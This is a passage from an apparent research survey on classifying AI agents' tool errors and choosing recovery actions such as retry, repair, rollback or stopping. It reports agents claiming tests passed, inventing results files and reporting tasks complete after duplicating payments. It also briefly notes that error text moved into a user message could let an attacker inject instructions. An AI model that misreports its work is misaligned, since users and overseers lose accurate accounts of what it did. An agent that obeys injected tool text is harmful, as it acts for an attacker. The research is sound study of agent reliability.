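4. If nothing matches, call it ambiguous.

The classifier checks the beginning of the result because a shell command can succeed and still print "TypeError" from a test it ran. In the third step, it checks the unrecoverable list before the transient list, which matters when a message matches both. For example, "403 Forbidden: rate limit exceeded" contains "Forbidden", which is on the unrecoverable list, and "rate limit", which is on the transient list. The classifier would label this message unrecoverable and the agent would stop, although waiting might have worked. With the opposite order, the agent would retry some requests that can never succeed. Which mistake is worse depends on the tool.

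The order in which a classifier checks its rules can also change the apparent reason a model fails. Prejzner's classifier first checked for a wrong final answer, which it labelled an arithmetic failure, then for badly formatted output, and finally for missing answers or tools called in the wrong order. It labelled 130 of the 140 failures by one model, Llama-PLLuM-8B, as arithmetic. But 90 of the 140 had both a wrong answer and a problem with the tool calls. Only 39 matched a single rule, so reversing the order would relabel the other 101. A developer who trusted the original labels might give the model a calculator, while one who used the reversed order might work on how the model uses tools.

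One defect can produce several labels. Another model in the study sometimes wrote a tool's name in the field meant for the type of action. The parser rejected the step, which counted as a formatting problem, and the tool never ran, which counted as a call-order problem. Checking for formatting first gave the right diagnosis, since repairing the format fixed five of six affected tasks. For recovery, it generally makes sense to prioritize the earliest problem, because the later ones may be consequences of it.

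A multi-label scheme keeps every label that fits. In a separate set of arithmetic tasks, Prejzner found that 35 of 46 failures by one heavily compressed model, and 30 of 46 by another, had labels from more than one category. Keeping all the labels preserves evidence, but the workflow must then prioritize recovery actions instead of labels. Seven categories can combine in 127 ways, too many to write a response for each. A simpler policy is to let some labels block an action, such as an automatic retry, regardless of which other labels are present.

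Some failures fit no category, and a classifier without an "unknown" option will mislabel them. Woo and colleagues leave ambiguous errors unchanged, so the model sees the original message and decides how to respond, much as it would with a single error state. Their word lists classify about two thirds of the explicit errors on ToolMaze as ambiguous. They accept this because wrong advice can be worse than none. For example, an agent may keep retrying a permanent error that the classifier has labeled temporary.

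An empty "unknown" category may only mean that another category's rule is too broad. Prejzner's "unknown" category was empty for the arithmetic tasks partly because the first rule matched any wrong final answer, whatever the cause.

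## Failure taxonomies and how reliably their labels can be assigned

Researchers have published many taxonomies of agent failures, so developers don't have to invent their own categories. Most exist to explain failed runs afterwards, but a workflow needs a label while the run is still going. The label also has to be reliable, meaning that different people or programs would usually choose the same one for the same failure. People agree fairly well on whether something went wrong but less well on what kind of failure it was, and models have often done much worse.

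### What taxonomies divide by

Taxonomies can divide failures by where they arose, which component failed, the mechanism, or what would fix them. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) combines several of these, recording the stage of the workflow, the capability involved, the party responsible (the agent, something outside it, or both) and one of 65 specific types. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides failures by whether they show up in a run's reasoning, control flow or actions. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories for failures in systems of cooperating agents, each with an instruction for repairing the run.

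In the earlier example, the model queried an invented table, "high_schoolers", and the database returned an error. Under the published definitions, that failure would probably get these labels:

| Basis of the division | Label for the invented table name |
|---|---|
| Where the failure arose | Iterative execution |
| Which component failed | The agent |
| Mechanism | Tool misuse |
| Where the failure shows up | Action: incorrect tool call |
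| What would fix it | Unresolved runtime condition: resolve it before continuing |

Only the label based on the fix includes an action, and that action is vague. The model is supposed to resolve the error, but the label doesn't specify how. The other labels narrow the options. If the agent is at fault, waiting for the database to recover won't help, and "tool misuse" suggests changing the call. But the developer still has to decide that the workflow should list the tables, and knowing the stage helps almost not at all with that.

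A label based on the fix has its own drawback because it depends on what the workflow can do. If the agent has no permission to list tables, the right fix may be to ask the user, even though the failure mechanism is the same as when the agent can list them.

One failure can also fit several categories within a single taxonomy. Under Bi and colleagues' definitions, the invented name could count as an incorrect tool call, a runtime error, missing context (if the agent had never seen the list of tables) or overlooked context (if it had). The difference between the last two matters for recovery, because the workflow should fetch a missing list but only needs to point the model back to an overlooked one. So a label for the cause can still help to choose an action, if somebody has worked out which action suits each cause.

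Naming the party responsible for a failure is most useful to a developer who wants a permanent fix. Li, Bahsoon and Chen collected 1,196 failures from GitHub. About 65% of those they could classify fell into a single combination of stage and capability, taking an action during execution. Within that group, 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself, so knowing the stage and capability does little to help a developer decide who should deal with a failure.

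Li, Bahsoon and Chen also looked more closely at 50 failures and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of those 17 were external failures, all fixed outside the agent. The other seven were agent failures, four of which were fixed inside the agent. The sample is small and covers only repairs that people made to the software afterwards, so it doesn't show how an agent could recover during a run.

### Small schemes, large schemes and rare labels

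Published schemes range from a handful of categories to several dozen. Luan and colleagues' four cover violated task constraints, repeated or stalled progress, unresolved runtime conditions, and plans that don't match the agent's actions or their outcomes. In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues cover both bad decisions and errors in carrying them out. Bi and colleagues have ten:

- Reasoning: using the wrong context, not following instructions, lacking necessary context, or overlooking relevant context.
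- Control flow: continuing after the task is complete, stopping too early, or repeating steps without a reason.
- Action: doing something that contradicts the agent's own reasoning, calling a tool incorrectly, or hitting a runtime error.

A developer could plausibly write a response for each of these ten. That becomes harder with the three-level taxonomy in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). Pitre, Hou and colleagues built it from 3,211 failed debates, in which several models exchange answers over multiple rounds before the group settles on one. It has six broad categories and, by the count in the paper's appendix, 26 specific labels. They split the three most common labels into 11 finer ones. For example, "consensus/decision failure" includes "premature consensus", which includes "social convergence without verification", where agents agree mainly because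 the others do.

To find out how much data such a taxonomy needs, they drew random samples of the failed debates and counted how many of the 26 specific labels appeared at least once:

| Failed debates sampled | Specific labels found |
|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |
| 3,211 | 100% |

Fifty debates were enough to find all six broad categories and the 11 finest labels, which subdivide very common failures. The amount of data needed to find a category therefore depends more on its rarity than on its depth in the hierarchy. A developer can split a common category using a modest number of examples but needs a lot of data to find a rare one.

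The arithmetic behind the curve is simple. If a label applies to a share p of failures, the chance of seeing it at least once in n failures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Agents misread a tool's output in 14 of the 3,211 debates, or about 0.4%. At that rate, a sample of 50 has roughly a 20% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample would need nearly 700 debates to have a 95% chance. One example is too few to test a recovery action, and collecting 30 would take about 6,900 failed debates.

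The broadest labels fit too many failures to help a workflow choose between responses, even though annotators might agree on them almost perfectly. "Recovery/correction failure" applied to 94.9% of the failed debates, and "consensus/decision failure" to 83.4%.

### How far annotators agree

Researchers often measure reliability with kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

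κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which annotators agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often they use each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. κ can be much lower than the raw agreement rate. In Luan and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators chose the same main category in 89.9% of cases, but κ was only .62, which implies a chance agreement of about 73%. Chance agreement gets that high when annotators use one label much more often than the others.

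*RoboGaze* (2026) has the most direct comparison of coarse and fine labels, because the same annotators applied both to the same videos. Three senior annotators independently labelled 180 clips from robot world models, which generate footage of a robot carrying out a task. A typical failure is a gripper passing through a cup. Their agreement (κ) was .76 on whether a clip contained a failure, .68 on which of six dimensions the failure belonged to, and .58 on which of 30 exact types it was.

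The drop from .76 to .68 is a little hard to interpret because the first figure covers whole clips and the second covers individual events, including those only one annotator noticed. The drop from .68 to .58 is a cleaner comparison. When two annotators marked the same event, they agreed on its dimension 84% of the time and on its exact type 60% of the time.

Research on agents shows a similar pattern, though tool calls are very different from robot videos. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 synthetic agent runs, 497 of which include unsafe behaviour. Each unsafe run has one label for the source of the risk (out of 8), one for the failure mode (out of 14) and one for the resulting harm (out of 10). Three graduate students independently labelled 50 of the unsafe runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time for both source and harm, but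 only 67.3% of the time for failure mode, with individual scores from 60% to 72%. The failure mode describes what the agent did wrong, so it is probably the most useful of the three labels for a recovery policy.

Five reviewers checked all 1,000 runs before the benchmark was released. They changed only 5 of the verdicts on whether a run was safe but corrected 165 of the more specific labels, affecting about a quarter of the unsafe runs. These counts could understate the disagreement, because the reviewers started from existing labels and may have let doubtful ones stand.

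Pitre and colleagues measured agreement as the number of labels both annotators chose, divided by the number either chose. Across 200 failed debates, agreement was .82 for the broad categories and .73 for the specific ones.

Having few categories doesn't guarantee agreement, however. Luan and colleagues' three annotators labelled 536 failed runs and could assign each run more than one of four categories. Agreement (κ) was between .69 and .72 for three of the categories, but only .37 for "repeated or stalled progress". Annotators evidently found it hard to say when a sensible second attempt had become pointless repetition. A workflow with just these four error states would therefore have trouble recognising the one that should stop an agent from wasting its recovery budget.

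Li, Bahsoon and Chen's results also show that a long list of labels can do fairly well. A second annotator, who hadn't seen the original labels, coded 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers:

| What the annotators labelled | Possible labels | κ, GitHub | κ, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party responsible | 3 | .71 | .79 |
| Workflow stage | 5 | .69 | .61 |
| Capability involved | 6 | .67 | .63 |
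| Specific type | 65 | .65 | .72 |

For the GitHub failures, agreement on the 65 types was only slightly lower than agreement on the party responsible. For the research papers, agreement on type was higher than agreement on stage or capability, although with 80 records the difference could be partly due to chance. A concrete type such as "external API failure" may be easier to recognise than an abstract capability such as "self-regulation".

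These annotators read papers and GitHub threads in which people had often already discussed the cause of the failure, and sometimes the fix. An agent that has just received an error message has much less evidence for choosing a label.

### How well models assign the labels

On *ATBench*, the best model, a small one trained specifically to judge agent runs, identified the failure mode in 16.5% of the unsafe runs. GPT-5.4 correctly judged whether a run was safe 73.7% of the time but identified only 13.5% of the failure modes. Guessing uniformly at random among 14 labels would score about 7%.

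The comparison with the human figure of 67.3% is approximate, because the annotators labelled 50 runs and the models labelled all 497. OpenAI has also released much stronger models since GPT-5.4 that might do better, but the gap is large. In one run where the agent chose a malicious tool, all four models that Li, Luo and colleagues examined recognised the run as unsafe but gave broader explanations, such as the agent acting without confirmation. A workflow using that label might ask the user to approve the action and then call the malicious tool again.

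Bi and colleagues found similarly weak results when they simply gave a model the record of a failed run. The best model, GPT-5.1, attributed 18.15% of failures correctly. Their own system, AgentScope, breaks the problem into smaller parts:

1. Convert the run into a graph that records the purpose, action and result of each step.
2. Check each failure category separately. To detect an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning, for example, a model compares the purpose of the previous step with the tool call that followed.
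3. Collect the possible failures and choose the one that best explains the bad outcome.

AgentScope's accuracy on the researchers' dataset ranged from 28.38% to 54.13%. AgentScope may have some advantage on this test, because the researchers created the dataset by injecting failures into successful runs, and the same taxonomy guided both the injected failures and the checks. Even so, the improvement suggests that the task is difficult partly because a model is asked to read a long run and choose from a list in one go.

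Pitre and colleagues' results support this. Models that read a whole debate and assigned labels directly were unreliable, especially on the specific labels. The researchers' pipeline first summarised each debate, then extracted short descriptions of what went wrong with supporting evidence, and then matched those descriptions to labels. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrongly added labels, was .91 for broad categories and .84 for specific ones, measured against the annotators' agreed labels. The pipeline needed several model calls after each debate had ended, so it is better suited to analysing failures in bulk than to choosing a recovery action immediately.

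Li, Bahsoon and Chen report the highest agreement between a person and a model on a long list of failure types. DeepSeek-V3.1 and the main human annotator agreed with a κ of .81 on the GitHub failures and .72 on those from papers. The GitHub figure is suspicious because it is higher than the .65 between two people. Model suggestions helped propose candidate labels, so the human annotator's choices may not have been fully independent of the model's.

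### Why agreement falls

As categories get narrower, more of them closely resemble another category. In *RoboGaze*, three pairs of similar types accounted for about half of all disagreements about the exact type. One pair was an object changing shape and an object changing colour or texture. Annotators could agree on what they had seen and still choose different labels. In a workflow, this confusion is harmless if both labels lead to the same recovery action, but it becomes a problem when one leads to a retry and the other to a stop.

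Failures also tend to have several causes at once. Luan and colleagues' final labels average 2.77 categories per failed run, out of a possible four. All three annotators chose the same set of categories in only 52% of cases. A fourth annotator then reviewed every run and recorded the final categories, the main category and the step where the failure began. In 100 of the 536 runs, this final record matched none of the three original annotators' records.

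*ATBench* requires a single label, the one most central to the chain of events. This simplifies scoring but forces a choice between explanations that may both be right. Suppose an agent trusts a faulty tool result and then sends money without asking for confirmation. One annotator could reasonably choose the failure to check the result and another the missing confirmation, although the workflow would need to address both.

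Rare failure categories are harder to label reliably because annotators have fewer examples to learn from, and agreement on them is harder to measure because there are fewer cases to compare. The 50 runs in *ATBench*'s agreement study contain, on average, fewer than four examples of each failure mode. An overall agreement score from such a small sample can't show whether annotators would recognise the rare modes. A model trained on real failures would also have few examples of them to learn from.

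### Fine labels that stay reliable

Low agreement may partly reflect vague definitions, which better rules can fix. When Li, Bahsoon and Chen first piloted their taxonomy, κ was about .3 to .4. They then clarified the boundaries between categories, so that choosing the wrong tool while planning belongs to the planning stage, whereas giving the right tool a malformed argument belongs to execution. Later checks between two people gave the values of .61 to .79 in the table above. The pilot and the later checks weren't a controlled comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from different cases or more practice.

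*RoboGaze* gives more mixed evidence on how much rules help. Its annotators marked 73 events as fitting none of the 30 types. A senior reviewer then applied the rules already in the codebook and found that 52 of these events fit an existing type and only 12 fit none. But the three pairs of types that annotators confused most often also had written rules from the start, so even good rules evidently don't help much if people apply them inconsistently.

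A program can assign even fine labels consistently if the rule depends on something it can observe. PostgreSQL's "undefined_table" is a very fine category, yet any two programs that read the code will assign the same label. Luan and colleagues' annotators also agreed well on facts that the run records. κ was .81 for whether the failure began in an agent's action, a tool call, a tool result or the final answer, compared with .62 for the main category.

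Turning a judgement into an observable rule can change what the category means, though. Luan and colleagues count repetition as a failure only after the run has shown that the current plan can't succeed, so a retry with new information doesn't count. A program could instead check for three identical calls in a row and give the same answer every time. But Kraishan's trials showed that agents seldom repeat a call exactly, so this rule would miss most cases in which an agent keeps trying small variations of a hopeless plan.

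A reliable error label can also leave the cause open, since "undefined_table" is correct whatever made the table unavailable. A workflow that receives this code can safely list the tables instead of retrying the same query. Using separate categories for each possible cause would require more evidence, such as the name of the connected database or a record of recent changes, because otherwise the finer label would be a guess.

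Some taxonomies let annotators use a broader label when the evidence doesn't support a specific one. Li, Bahsoon and Chen use a general category when the responsible party is clear but the exact mechanism isn't, and 77 of their 1,196 GitHub failures went into the general category for causes outside the agent. *RoboGaze* has three types for cases where the video doesn't show enough to decide. Similarly, a workflow can label a failure "undefined table" when it receives the database's error code, and "tool error" when it receives only a flag that the call failed.

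## Matching recovery actions to failure categories

A failure category is useful for recovery if the workflow has an action that works on most of the failures in that category. Every recovery action depends on an assumption about the cause, for example that the fault will clear by itself or that another tool can do the same job. A recovery mismatch occurs when that assumption is wrong. If the failed step was a write (an operation that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment), the workflow also has to determine whether repeating it is safe.

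### Repeating or repairing the call

Retry with backoff repeats the same call after a pause and lengthens the pause after each failure, so that an overloaded server has time to recover. It suits failures whose cause is temporary and unrelated to the contents of the call, such as a rate limit, where a service refuses requests that arrive too quickly. Waiting can't fix a malformed argument or a missing permission.

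Argument repair changes the call before sending it again. It requires a working tool and an agent that can find the right value. An error message such as "old_string must not be empty" identifies the problem. If the message is vague, the agent may guess, and a guess can be worse than the original error. For example, an invented customer number could pass every format check and belong to a different customer.

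### Finding another route

Tool substitution sends the request to a different tool. It assumes that the fault is in the first tool and that the replacement does the same job. It fails if both tools depend on the same broken service, or if the replacement returns data in a form that later steps can't use.

Fresh retrieval fetches information again when the agent's copy is missing, out of date or corrupt. It works only if the source now has the right data.

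Replanning changes the remaining steps, which can get around a broken tool that has no direct substitute. It depends on there being another route to the goal and on the agent knowing which part of its plan has failed. It also tends to take a lot of extra computation, since the agent may redo work that was fine.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built the ToolMaze benchmark to test whether agents choose the right response. It has 400 tasks, each with a fault at a chosen step. The fault is either temporary, affecting only the first call, or permanent, and it produces either an explicit error or a plausible wrong result. Agents should repeat the call if the fault is temporary and find another route if it is permanent. The simplest tasks have no other route, so there the right response to a permanent fault is to stop and report it. Nine models, using a prompt that warned them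 about tool failures, recovered at these average rates:

| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Plausible wrong result | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Agents were much better at repeating a call than at giving up on it and doing something else. Zhu and colleagues describe agents getting stuck in loops of futile attempts, especially on tasks with many possible routes. The figure for temporary wrong results was low even though calling the tool again would have returned good data. The agents mostly trusted the first result, so they had no reason to call again.

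The warning in the prompt helped more with temporary faults than with permanent ones. For explicit errors, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's task success from 49.0% to 75.5% when the fault was temporary, close to its 77.0% without faults. When the fault was permanent, success rose only from 27.0% to 39.5%. A general warning evidently isn't enough to make an agent good at finding another way to complete the task.

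### Undoing, asking and stopping

Rollback undoes completed steps to return to an earlier state. It assumes that the steps are reversible and that the workflow has an accurate record of them. Restoring a file from a saved copy usually works, but an email can't be unsent. If the record is inaccurate, an agent that tries to refund a duplicate charge may refund the original one instead.

Asking a person for help works only if they can answer in time and either know something the agent doesn't or can do something it can't, such as grant a permission.

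Stopping is appropriate only if no other available action will work. An agent can stop too early, when one more attempt would have cleared the fault. It can also stop working but present an unfinished or invented result as complete, which turns an explicit failure into a silent one.

### Writes that may already have happened

A timeout error is the same whether or not a payment went through, so retrying could duplicate it, while stopping could leave the bill unpaid.

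The standard protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program attaches to a request. The service runs a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result if the same key arrives again. This makes a payment safe to repeat, but only if the service supports idempotency keys.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this uncertainty. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and keeps a hidden record of every effect, so it also catches duplicates the agent doesn't notice. These are some of its faults:

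| What the agent sees | What happened | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | The write never ran | Check, then send it again |
| Timeout | The write ran, but the reply was lost | Check, then move on |
| Timeout | The write is delayed and will run later | Send it again with the same key, or wait and ask a person |
| Timeout on a batch | Half of the batch ran | Check, then send only the missing rows |
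| Success | The network delivered the request twice | Attach a key before the first attempt |

When a timed-out write had already run and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always checked before retrying. When the write was delayed, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. They checked, found nothing, and sent the write again, and then the original also ran. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of episodes, and no error appeared.

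Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of delayed writes. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time T when the original write never ran, which means it must resend the write by then. If the original is only delayed, every check returns the same result as if it had never run, until it runs and becomes visible, so the agent also resends the write in this case. If completed writes take time λ to become visible, the agent will cause a duplicate whenever the original is delayed by more than T + λ.

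Waiting before the check helps if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds and a program that waited 120 seconds before checking, the agent completed the task without duplicates in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour gave a success rate of 84%, and the average episode took about 50 minutes. When a program automatically attached keys to every write, the success rate was 94% and the average episode took 1.5 minutes.

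When the service accepted keys on every write, agents attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In tests with delayed writes, every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. The service treats a retry with a changed key as a new request.

Li added a common kind of retry program that repeats any call up to three times, with backoff, after a timeout, a server error or a rate limit. The share of episodes with exactly the right effects fell from 72% to 50%, because the program had often duplicated the write before the model saw any error. A narrower program that retried only after codes 429 (too many requests) and 503 (service unavailable) did no harm. In LIMBO, both codes mean that the service hasn't carried out the request, though a real service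 might not be so consistent.

This is good evidence for separating failures by whether the operation could have run. ToolMaze treats server errors and gateway timeouts as temporary faults and gives credit for retrying them, but it doesn't count duplicate effects. A policy that scores well on ToolMaze could therefore still charge customers twice. Li's results suggest a rule like this:

| What the error shows | Repeating is harmless | Repeating could duplicate something |
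|---|---|---|
| The call did not run, and the cause is temporary | Wait and retry | Wait and retry |
| The call may have run | Retry | Check first, and ask a person if the check can't settle it |
| The call cannot succeed as written | Repair it or stop | Repair it or stop |

Whether a call is safe to repeat affects the response only when the call may already have run, and a retry flag like LDP's doesn't cover that safety. Switching tools carries the same risk as retrying. If a payment may have gone through, sending it through a second provider can also charge the customer twice, and the first provider's idempotency key won't work with the second.

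Asking a person worked fairly well in LIMBO. When a service had no way to check past writes, the strongest models asked a simulated operator in 87% of episodes in which a write had run fully or partly despite an error, or was going to run later. They caused duplicates in 13%. When ordinary writes could be checked, they usually checked instead of asking, and caused duplicates in around 30%. A check that can't detect a delayed write was worse than no check at all because the agents relied on it. (The operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes, which is optimistic.)

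Rollback can't fully repair a duplicate. Li counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate because the customer was still charged twice. Agents also seldom knew there was anything to undo. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

### Four kinds of error

*Same Error, Different Recovery*, the study whose classifier appeared earlier, has the most direct test of matching a few categories to actions. Woo and colleagues sort tool errors into four kinds:

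| Kind | Example | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | A data service is temporarily unavailable (503) | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The text to replace is empty | Correct the argument and call again |
| Unrecoverable | A data service requires a token the agent lacks (403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing, or a command exits with an error | Depends on the context |

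The model receives a fixed sentence of guidance for each of the first three kinds of error. For a transient error, the guidance is that the failure is temporary and the same call should succeed if repeated.

The classifier uses word lists to label errors. "Permission denied" marks an error as unrecoverable, "Too Many Requests" and "Service Unavailable" mark it as transient, and "must not be empty" and "Invalid parameters" mark it as fixable. Woo and colleagues took the phrases from the documentation and code of common languages, libraries and protocols. They left out "not available" and the code 404 because services use them for both temporary and permanent problems. They also treat a shell command that times out as ambiguous, since it may time out again.

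For most programs, though, the transient list includes "timed out" and "Internal Server Error", the two signals that were most dangerous for writes in LIMBO. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier can't tell whether a call is safe to repeat. They recommend giving the retry advice only for calls that read data, are idempotent, or are protected against duplicates. They haven't built or tested this restriction, and their controlled tests used only tools that read data.

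### Where the model sees the error

A correct category may not be enough if the model doesn't follow the advice that comes with it. Woo and colleagues tested this by changing where the error and the guidance appear in the conversation. In one version, the error stays in the tool's reply, as it normally does. In the other, the program deletes the failed call and its reply, and describes the failure in a note at the end of the user's message. They tested each version with and without guidance.

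The first study used 60 invented scenarios, such as looking up a flight or a parcel, with three kinds of error. Two models show the range of results:

| Version | Qwen3-8B repeats a transient call | Qwen3-8B stops when it should | Llama-3.1-8B repeats a transient call | Llama-3.1-8B stops when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the tool's reply | 0% | 100% | 98% | 2% |
| Error in the tool's reply, with guidance | 8% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
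| Note in the user's message | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| Note in the user's message, with guidance | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B almost never retried when the advice to retry was in the tool's reply, but always did when the same sentence was in the user's message. Most of the other models also benefited from both the note and the guidance. The note without guidance made two models keep calling tools when they should have stopped.

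The program in these tests already had the correct error type, so these scores measure whether the model follows advice about the error. They don't show that the model can identify the type on its own.

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem from the other models, retrying almost everything, including calls that could never succeed. With the note and guidance, it kept calling the failed tool until it ran out of turns in 55 of 60 unrecoverable cases. With the stronger wording "Do not call any tool again" in the note, it stopped in none of the 60 cases.

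Keeping the failed call in the conversation and adding a new user message after it made Llama-3.1-8B stop in 59 of 60 cases. The model also stopped more often when the conversation contained two or three of its own failed calls. Woo and colleagues conclude that whether it stopped depended on the structure of the conversation, though they don't claim to know why.

They then tested this version on new scenarios with 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. It fixed the stopping problem in the larger Llama model too. With unrecoverable errors, Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases when the program left the error in the tool's reply, 2% when it deleted the failed call, and 100% when it kept the call and added a new user message.

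The new message's advantage over deleting the failed call came almost entirely from Llama models. It raised correct actions by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 points among the larger ones, but without the two main Llama models, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2 points. Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse with the new message.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 places in real coding sessions, testing one model from each size group. Compared with leaving the error alone, the new message raised the rate of correct actions by 34.4 percentage points for both models. Its advantage over deleting the failed call was less certain. The larger model acted correctly 57.8% of the time with the message and 45.6% with deletion. The smaller model's rates were 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. The 30 places came from only six sessions, so these results may not generalise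 well.

### Effects on whole tasks

In the last set of tests, the program had to detect and classify errors itself. Woo and colleagues built the classifier and the new user message into an inference engine, the software that turns a conversation into model input and runs the model. They then compared the engine with this recovery feature on and off.

On ToolMaze, the feature raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The smaller models gained almost entirely on temporary faults, where their success rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3%. On permanent faults, their success rate rose only from 48.3% to 51.0%.

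The test used only the simplest level of ToolMaze, where no other route exists, so an agent passed on a permanent fault if it reached the broken tool and then called no others. Passing means the agent stopped, not that it completed the task. The test can't show whether the feature would help an agent find a substitute.

The classifier limited the gain because it gave no guidance for 66.3% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. It gave correct guidance for 29.8% and wrong guidance for 3.9%, so when it gave guidance, it was wrong about one time in nine. Every wrong label treated a permanent error as temporary.

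A program given the exact kind of each injected fault beat the recovery feature by a further 16.8 points with the smaller models and 18.5 with the larger ones, even though it put its guidance in the tool's reply, which had worked less well in the earlier tests. This suggests that recognising the error matters more than where the advice appears. However, the two programs differed in both error recognition and advice placement, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of correct categories.

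In contrast, the recovery feature had no measurable effect on explicit errors in Loud/Quiet, Kraishan's set of 24 multi-step tasks, with changes of −1.1 and +0.5 points for the two groups of models. Knowing the exact kind of fault didn't help either, so poor classification can't be the main reason. Loud/Quiet measures how closely a task's final state matches the intended one, and correcting one step may have little effect on that match.

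Woo and colleagues also tried the feature with a real coding agent, Qwen Code, on six small projects. Each task required data from a service, and in one condition the service always refused access. Two models attempted each task with and without the feature, for 12 runs each way. In each of the 12 runs with the feature, the agent made one request to the service, reported the access problem and did not write a results file.

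Without the feature, a keyword search counted seven of the 12 final messages as reports of the problem. When Woo and colleagues read them, they found that one claimed the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two came with a results file the agent had invented. This is probably the study's most useful practical result, because a made-up results file can cause more trouble than an unfinished task, but it comes from one agent and six tasks. When the service failed only temporarily, the larger model passed all six tasks with the feature and three without it, while the smaller model passed two with it and three without.

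The paper gives several other limits. The models come from only three families, all the text is in English, and every run used the model's single most likely output, so the results may differ under ordinary random sampling. The new user message could also create a security problem, which Woo and colleagues didn't test. The message copies text from a tool into a part of the conversation that models tend to trust more, so an attacker could use a malicious error message to give the agent instructions.

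### Which strategies accompany success

The studies so far test whether agents take an action the researchers chose in advance. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) examines what agents do without such guidance. Nine models, all from 2025, wrote code to carry out 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The benchmark compared each service's data before and after the run, so a task failed if the agent changed anything it shouldn't have.

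A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled about 4,000 runs using 31 narrow error types. For reporting, Pysklo and colleagues merged these into six categories. (The published mapping leaves out two types, refusals and "other".) A run could have errors from several categories:

| Category | Examples | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning failure | Time-zone mistakes, forgotten steps, endless loops | 53.6% |
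| Parameter error | A missing field, an invented ID | 43.3% |
| Hallucination | Claiming an action that never happened | 36.8% |
| Incomplete execution | Leaving out part of the task | 29.5% |
| Execution error | Malformed output, code that crashes | 19.6% |
| Endpoint selection | Calling the wrong function of the service | 10.3% |

Execution errors were the easiest to recover from. When agents had the service's documentation, 54.8% of runs with such an error still passed. A crash usually produces an explicit message, and the agent can rewrite its code and try again. This category is reasonably useful for choosing a recovery action because malformed output and crashing code need much the same response.

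No run with an endpoint error passed, with or without documentation, but documentation reduced these errors to 0.5% of runs. For these errors, giving the agent the right information beforehand worked better than relying on recovery. Documentation also raised the recovery rate by 21.3 percentage points for parameter errors and 20.8 for reasoning failures.

Incomplete execution also had a recovery rate of zero, but this is partly by definition, because an agent that leaves out a required part of the task can't pass. The reasoning failure category is too broad to guide recovery because it merges 16 types. For example, an agent that has confused two time zones needs a different response from one stuck in a loop.

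Pysklo and colleagues also labelled the recovery strategies in each run and compared the scores of runs that used a strategy with those of runs by the same model that didn't:

| Strategy | Share of runs | Difference in score, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the correct value | 79.8% | +0.5 to +27.6 |
| Check that conditions are met before retrying | 46.3% | −0.1 to +13.0 |
| Break the work into smaller steps | 86.8% | −8.2 to +31.5 |
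| Retry with changed parameters | 49.8% | −16.9 to +2.6 |
| Switch to another tool | 7.6% | −18.4 to +1.3 |
| Use a backup method | 7.4% | −25.7 to −0.4 |
| Repeat the same call | 12.1% | −36.2 to +0.8 |

Looking up the right value was most clearly associated with higher scores, and repeating the same call with lower ones. The paper describes plain repetition as harmful for every model, but for gpt-oss-120b the difference was +0.8 points, which is effectively zero. Breaking work into steps was associated with much higher scores for most models but lower scores for DeepSeek-v3.2, the best model in the test, so it is less dependable than the average suggests.

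Pysklo and colleagues point out that these are associations. A strategy may look bad because agents use it when a run is already going badly, and harder tasks could lead to both more recovery attempts and lower scores. The labels may also be somewhat biased, because the labelling model had access to each run's score and might have labelled the same behaviour differently in a failed run.

The benefit of looking things up is also hard to interpret because about two thirds of the tasks didn't give the agent the IDs it needed. The agent had to look them up even if nothing had gone wrong, so runs without a lookup would often fail for that reason alone. Only 0.3% of these runs involved waiting for a temporary fault to clear, so the poor scores for repeating a call are little evidence of how well it works when a service fails briefly and then recovers.

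The table can't be used to rank recovery actions, as switching tools shows most clearly. Switching was associated with lower scores for eight of the nine models, but it is the right response to a permanent fault in many ToolMaze tasks. A workflow that avoided switching because of these scores would get stuck whenever a tool failed permanently.

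## When splitting a failure category pays: a worked calculation

The average score for a recovery action is hard to use because it combines failures that need that action with failures that don't. Splitting a category separates these failures, but the benefit depends on how much their best responses differ, how well the workflow can tell them apart and how many attempts it can make. The calculation here uses invented numbers for illustration and does not estimate how real agents perform.

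### The model

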